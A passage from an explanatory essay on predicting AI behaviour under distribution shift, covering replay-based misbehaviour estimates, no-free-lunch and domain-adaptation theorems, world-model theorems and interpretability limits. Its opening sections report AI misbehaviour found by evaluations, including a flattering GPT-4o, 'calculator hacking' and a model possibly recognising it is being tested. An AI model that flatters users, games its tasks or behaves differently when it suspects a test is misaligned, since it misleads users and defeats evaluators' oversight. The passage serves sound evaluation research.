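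Tool calls are harder to replay because their results depend on files and websites that may have changed. Williams and colleagues studied coding sessions by OpenAI's staff and had another model imitate the tools' responses. When the model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and other records, a judge mistook the imitation for the real session 49.5% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Without that access, the judge did so 11.6% of the time.

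Outsiders don't have a company's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models. For the three models in their main comparison, the predicted rates of misbehaviour were on average within about threefold of the real rates, which is surprisingly close given that the conversations were two or three years old. The errors were about 37 times as large for misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, which are rare in WildChat, as for other misbehaviour.

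Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a judge found anything wrong with their replies. For the 11 models that also appeared in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, the two rankings were nearly identical. This might mean ordinary chats reveal how a model will behave when the stakes are high. But Petri's scores may depend mostly on common faults such as making things up, in which case the agreement would show much less. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which explanation is right.

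Replays with the flattering version of GPT-4o would have produced many flattering replies, as the A/B test did, but someone would still have had to look for flattery to catch it. The 19 categories that Sheahan and Carroll tracked include emotional reliance but not flattery. Williams and colleagues also ran an automated search for misbehaviour outside their list, and say it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. They know of no other new problem from that period, so this is limited evidence that such a search would find the next one.

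Replaying old conversations can also miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. And old conversations can't show what people will ask of a model with new abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, which uses its own staff's coding sessions to check how realistic its tests are, describes a related problem in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). Many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models, so there are no past conversations to replay, and a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

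## What has to be known besides the record

Replaying old conversations helps a developer predict future ones only if the two are alike, and the old conversations can't show whether they are. The other cases also needed an extra assumption, such as that hurricanes just beyond the record behave like those within it. Mathematicians have proved how little a learner can infer without such assumptions, and which assumptions are enough.

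### No free lunch

Suppose you eat oatmeal three mornings in a row and guess each morning, from the earlier ones, whether it will be tasty. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) use this example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* to show how the theorems work. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. Any guessing rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in three and three in one, so on average it is wrong half the time. If the first two bowls were tasty, two histories remain, and the third bowl is tasty in only one of them.

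The same counting works for any finite problem. If there are n possible inputs and k possible answers, and you know the right answers to m of the inputs, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit what you know. For any other input, each answer is correct under exactly 1/k of those rules.

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that, averaged evenly over all possible problems, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside its training data. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares two scientists. One chooses the method with the best score on held-out data, and the other chooses the method with the worst. Over all possible problems, each scientist outperforms the other equally often.

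This does not show that held-out tests are useless. Averaging evenly over all possible problems amounts to assuming that past cases carry no information about new ones, and under that assumption nobody could learn anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no good reason to assume this, and Wolpert uses the even average as a tool for comparing algorithms, not as a description of the world. A weaker result holds without the assumption. Every method that works from data alone does badly on some problem where another method does well.

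The problems people want to solve are far from an even sample of all possible problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. If you label pictures by tossing a coin, there is at most a 1 in 512 chance that a program at least ten bits shorter than the list of labels could produce it. Labels in real datasets can usually be compressed by much more than ten bits. Neural networks also tend to favour simple patterns, even on data they were not designed for. When Goldblum and colleagues turned tables about airline delays and advertising clicks into images, networks built for photographs fitted the correct labels better than random ones.

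Wolpert replies to such arguments that showing problems are unevenly distributed doesn't show which learner suits them. The same counting applies to the fact that past problems have mostly been simple, because that is another record of success. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary species. Each creature has a fixed rule that turns any of 19 numbers into one of the same set. One of the numbers comes up each day, and only creatures whose rule returns it unchanged survive. The first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained every possible rule equally often, only one survivor in 19 gets through a new number on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. If simple rules were more common at the start, many more survive.

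This adds numbers to von Glasersfeld's account of viability. Requiring three days of success had removed most of the creatures, but whether the survivors would succeed on the fourth depended on which creatures variation had produced beforehand. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that any learner must start with a bias that it did not get from data. They favour rules that a short program could produce from the information the learner already has. But how short a program is depends on the language and the information available, much as the simplicity of "green" depended on how experience is divided into features. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) likewise finds that the link between simplicity and success on new data depends on an assumption about the problem.

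The need for knowledge besides the record will frustrate someone who wants to answer Hume, but a developer usually starts with a good deal of accepted knowledge. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules that someone has chosen for the problem. Learning theory can then guarantee that the algorithm will do about as well as the best candidate. Whether any candidate is good depends on the subject matter, as Norton's material theory of induction would suggest.

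### A bound on error in a new condition

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what a developer would need to know to limit a classifier's error after a shift. Leaving aside sampling error, their answer for a classifier h is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \lambda$$

The first term on the right is the classifier's error in the old condition. The second is half of d, a distance between the old inputs and the new ones. Any two candidate rules may disagree at different rates on old and new inputs, and ½d is the largest such difference over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, old condition plus new, that any single candidate rule achieves.

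If the old error is 0.02, half the distance is 0.30 and λ is 0.05, the new error is at most 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.37. The classifier was 98% accurate under the old conditions, but the bound guarantees only that it will be at least 63% accurate under the new ones, though it may do much better.

For the proof, suppose the best single rule has an error of 0.02 in the old condition and 0.03 in the new one. The classifier and this rule can disagree on an old input only if one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04 of the old inputs. Given the distance between the two conditions, that share can rise by at most 0.30, to 0.34 of the new inputs. The classifier can be wrong on a new input only if it disagrees with the best rule or the best rule is wrong, so its error there is at most 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37.

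A developer can estimate the first term from labelled examples of the old condition. Estimating the second takes only unlabelled inputs from both conditions, and in practice people approximate it by training another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. But λ depends on the right answers in the new condition, and *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that it generally can't be estimated without labels from that condition.

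Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on some people's email and used on a new person's. If everybody agrees on what spam is, λ is probably small. But if the new user hates newsletters that the others want, no single rule suits them all, and λ could be large even though the emails look the same. Raising λ from 0.05 to 0.50 in the worked example would raise the limit to 0.82 without changing the two terms the developer could measure.

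Estimating the distance from samples adds a term to the bound. For a simple class of rules with a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) of 10, that term is still about 0.20 with 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each condition and 95% confidence. A large neural network can have a VC dimension in the millions, so the formula rarely gives a useful number for such a network and is more useful as a list of what can go wrong.

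### When no method can succeed

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that looking at the new inputs and adjusting to them is not, in general, enough for a learner to succeed in a new condition. For example, the inputs could be closely spaced points on a line, numbered in order. The old condition contains only the odd points, all labelled 0, and the new one contains only the even points, without labels. Each candidate rule cuts the line at one place and gives a different label on each side. Such rules can hardly separate the odd points from the even ones, so the distance they measure between the two sets is tiny.

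The old data contain nothing about the even points, which might all be 0 or all be 1. The learner gets the same data either way, so it gives the same answers. If those answers are wrong on 30% of the even points in one case, they are wrong on 70% in the other. Any learner is therefore wrong on at least half of the even points in one of the two cases. This is also a pure case of covariate shift, since a single rule, "odd points are 0 and even points are 1", could be right throughout.

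The theorems concern three common assumptions: the inputs are similar in both conditions, one candidate rule does well in both, and the right answer to any given input stays the same. The first two together are enough to guarantee success, and the third can't replace either of them.

Reweighting isn't reliable in general either. Suppose old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The right answer is 1 below 0.7, 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 again above 0.9. The new inputs are all above 0.9. Using all the old data, the best rule with a single cut answers 1 below 0.7 and 0 above it, so it answers 0 to every new input. Reweighting the old data to resemble the new inputs leads to the answer 1 instead. This corrects every answer if the right answer above 0.9 is still 1, but makes every answer wrong if it has changed to 0. A learner cannot tell which has happened without a label from the new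 condition. Cai and colleagues gained 11 points by reweighting the older people in their census data, but that gain depended on the relation between age and employment staying much the same.

Even very similar conditions can be hard to adapt to. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a 2012 theorem by Shai Ben-David and Ruth Urner about a case where every input is at least half as common in the old condition as in the new one. The number of examples a learner needs can still grow with the square root of the number of possible inputs. With a trillion possible inputs, a learner allowed an error of 0.1 and a 10% chance of failure needs at least about 775,000 examples, although one labelled example from the new condition would have been enough in that problem.

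*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a matching result about estimating a classifier's accuracy. With no restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be worked out only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine how the right answers depend on the inputs. No estimation method can therefore work for every kind of shift, which fits the mixed results of the ten methods that Yu and colleagues compared.

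These theorems describe worst cases, and most shifts are milder than the one in the example of the odd and even points. A learner can also avoid some failures by declining to answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes learners that inspect the new inputs and must either produce a rule with low error or reject the new data. Engineers want something similar from a car, which should recognise when it has left its operating domain. But even these learners need some assumption about the right answers.

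Another option is to treat conditions as a sample. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) proves how many training conditions are enough for a learner to do well in a new one drawn from the same population, and that in general not many fewer are enough. The 3/n rule gives a simple version. If a medical system works in 30 hospitals chosen at random from a country's hospitals, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 10% of the country's hospitals. Data on a million patients from one hospital could not support that conclusion. The sample of 30 does not support conclusions about hospitals abroad, or about the same hospitals in ten years.

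### From success under many shifts to a causal model

All these results limit what success can show. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, however, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that if an agent makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, its behaviour contains an approximate causal model of that environment.

Their proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its guess. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a lawn is wet, and somebody always tells it what has been done to the lawn. When the sprinkler is forced on, the lawn gets wet with probability 0.8, so the best guess is "wet". When somebody dries the lawn by hand, the best guess is "dry". Now suppose the sprinkler is forced on with probability q, and otherwise somebody dries the lawn. The chance of a wet lawn is 0.8q, so a perfect agent changes its guess when 0.8q = 0.5, at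 q = 0.625.

An observer who doesn't know the 0.8 can recover it from the agent's behaviour by dividing 0.5 by 0.625, the point at which the agent switches. If repeating this with the sprinkler forced off gives a different probability, the sprinkler affects the lawn. With enough such mixtures, the observer can work out how all the causes of the outcome affect one another, including those the agent never observes directly. If the agent falls slightly short of perfect, the recovered model has a small error that grows in proportion to the shortfall.

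The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The agent does well under every mixture of local changes to every variable in the environment. A local change sets or alters a variable without looking at the others.
- The variables are fixed in advance, have finitely many values, and include every common cause of any two of them. The observer knows them and what counts as success.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. This covers classification and prediction but leaves out most robots. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that drops this restriction.
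- No single way of deciding is best in every possible environment.

The result also holds only for "almost all" environments, because in a few finely balanced ones a cause can change without altering the best decision. It assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred, but this doesn't weaken the conclusion, because coping with unannounced changes would require at least as much knowledge.

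### From many goals to a model of one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Here a world model is a set of estimates of how likely each action in each state is to lead to each next state.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp with some unknown probability. The agent presses it 100 times and can succeed either by having the lamp light at most k times or by having it light more than k times, but its first move commits it to one of these outcomes. A capable agent chooses the more likely one. If, as k increases, its choice changes at about 30, the probability that a press lights the lamp must be about 0.3. The observer learns this from the agent's choices alone.

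Suppose the agent can reach every goal made of up to n steps at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ is the recovered estimate, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for a transition with probability P = 0.5. For a rare transition with P = 0.01, it is at most 0.021, about twice the probability. An agent can therefore meet this standard even if its behaviour is consistent with the rare event never happening. Competence at long tasks reveals a good deal about common events but possibly nothing about rare ones, which are often what people worry about when a system faces new conditions.

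The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. It also assumes that the agent can see the whole environment, can eventually get from any state to any other, has at least two actions, and doesn't choose at random. The agent must also plan ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that its next action must achieve while its behaviour contains no information about the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment.

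Another test of the method used an agent in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that real agents needn't meet the theorem's strict condition for the method to work, although the environment was tiny.

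### Do the theorems refute von Glasersfeld?

Success can show more than fit if these theorems' assumptions can ever hold. Von Glasersfeld argued that it shows only fit, because many differently shaped keys can open one lock. But suppose a locksmith alters the lock in every possible way, tells the burglar each time what he has changed, and the burglar always opens it. The burglar's choices then reveal how the lock works, because enough variety in the tests rules out every rival account that disagrees about the mechanism.

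But von Glasersfeld could accept much of this. The theorems start from a fixed list of variables, which resemble the bricklayer's bricks, and the recovered model describes how those variables affect one another. He never denied that people can find regularities among the things they experience, only that they can compare their concepts with a world beyond experience. Neither theorem addresses that comparison, so the theorems limit his argument from many keys without weakening his scepticism about reality.

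The fixed list also matters in practice, because an agent could cope with every change to the listed variables and still fail when an unlisted one changes. An engineer listing the variables at a dark traffic light, for example, might include the other cars, the pedestrians and the weather, but not the number of robotaxis asking remote staff for help.

The theorems give little support for expecting success in an untried condition. Richens and Everitt assume success under every local change, so applying their theorem to an agent means already assuming that the agent will succeed under the untried ones. They expect that success under fewer changes would reveal part of the causal model, but they don't prove how much. Similarly, when a model trained on one ocean's hurricanes successfully forecasts another's, its success suggests that it had learned something general about hurricanes but doesn't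 show how general.

The theorems do support extending a record in one way, to new goals. A causal model is enough to work out good decisions for any other goal that depends on the same variables. In the 2025 theorem, success at a small set of simple goals determines a model that could be used to plan for any goal in that environment. The theorem concerns the information contained in the agent's behaviour, and its proof does not show that the agent itself will use that information when given a new goal.

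### Evidence from inside a system

Richens and colleagues worked from behaviour alone. Inspecting internals can sometimes distinguish systems that behave alike. In the earlier example, a long record of familiar successes left Broad and Narrow equally probable. Suppose researchers know that a certain internal mechanism occurs in 80% of broad systems and 20% of narrow ones. Finding it would raise the chance of success in the new condition from 0.5 to 0.8, which no number of further tests in familiar conditions could do. Those percentages are hard to get, because somebody first has to inspect many systems and then see how they behave in new conditions.

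Internal evidence is stronger when researchers change something inside a system and observe the effect. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment on a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. The experimenters found a representation of the board inside the network and edited it. The network's predictions changed to match the edited board, even when that board could not have occurred in training. This shows that the network used the representation and could do so somewhat beyond its training distribution, neither of which would have been shown by finding the representation alone.

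Internal evidence predicted behaviour on new data in a study of emergent misalignment by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues. They used a model's activity before fine-tuning to forecast how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Their method needs the test questions, however, so it can't predict misaligned answers to questions that nobody has thought to ask.

Barman and colleagues found that extra number codes made the last digit of a sum much easier to read from a model's internal values. This promising sign was misleading, because the model still failed on longer numbers. It may not have used the information, or it may have lacked another part of the procedure, such as carrying.

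Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, explain why such signs can fail. Suppose a translation model is trained on text in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors, and researchers find a neuron that becomes active whenever the model chooses a masculine word in Spanish. The neuron might respond to doctors or to men, and no example from the training distribution can show which. An explanation of a system's internals can therefore be underspecified for the same reason as the system itself. To choose between the two explanations of the neuron, the researchers would have to try a sentence about a female doctor.

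Lee and colleagues list real examples of the problem. Researchers often look for concepts inside language models with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into features. One team used chat transcripts to find a feature connected with refusing requests, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. A 2025 study found that changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity worked on some inputs and failed on others. Lee and colleagues think such methods could eventually predict failures, but judge that none of the four common families of methods they assess yet gives explanations that are testable, reproducible and predictive.

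An explanation of a system's internals therefore needs its own record of predictions that came true in conditions where they could have failed. Rivadeneira Quintero's addition procedures allow this check because their column limit predicts which sums should go wrong.
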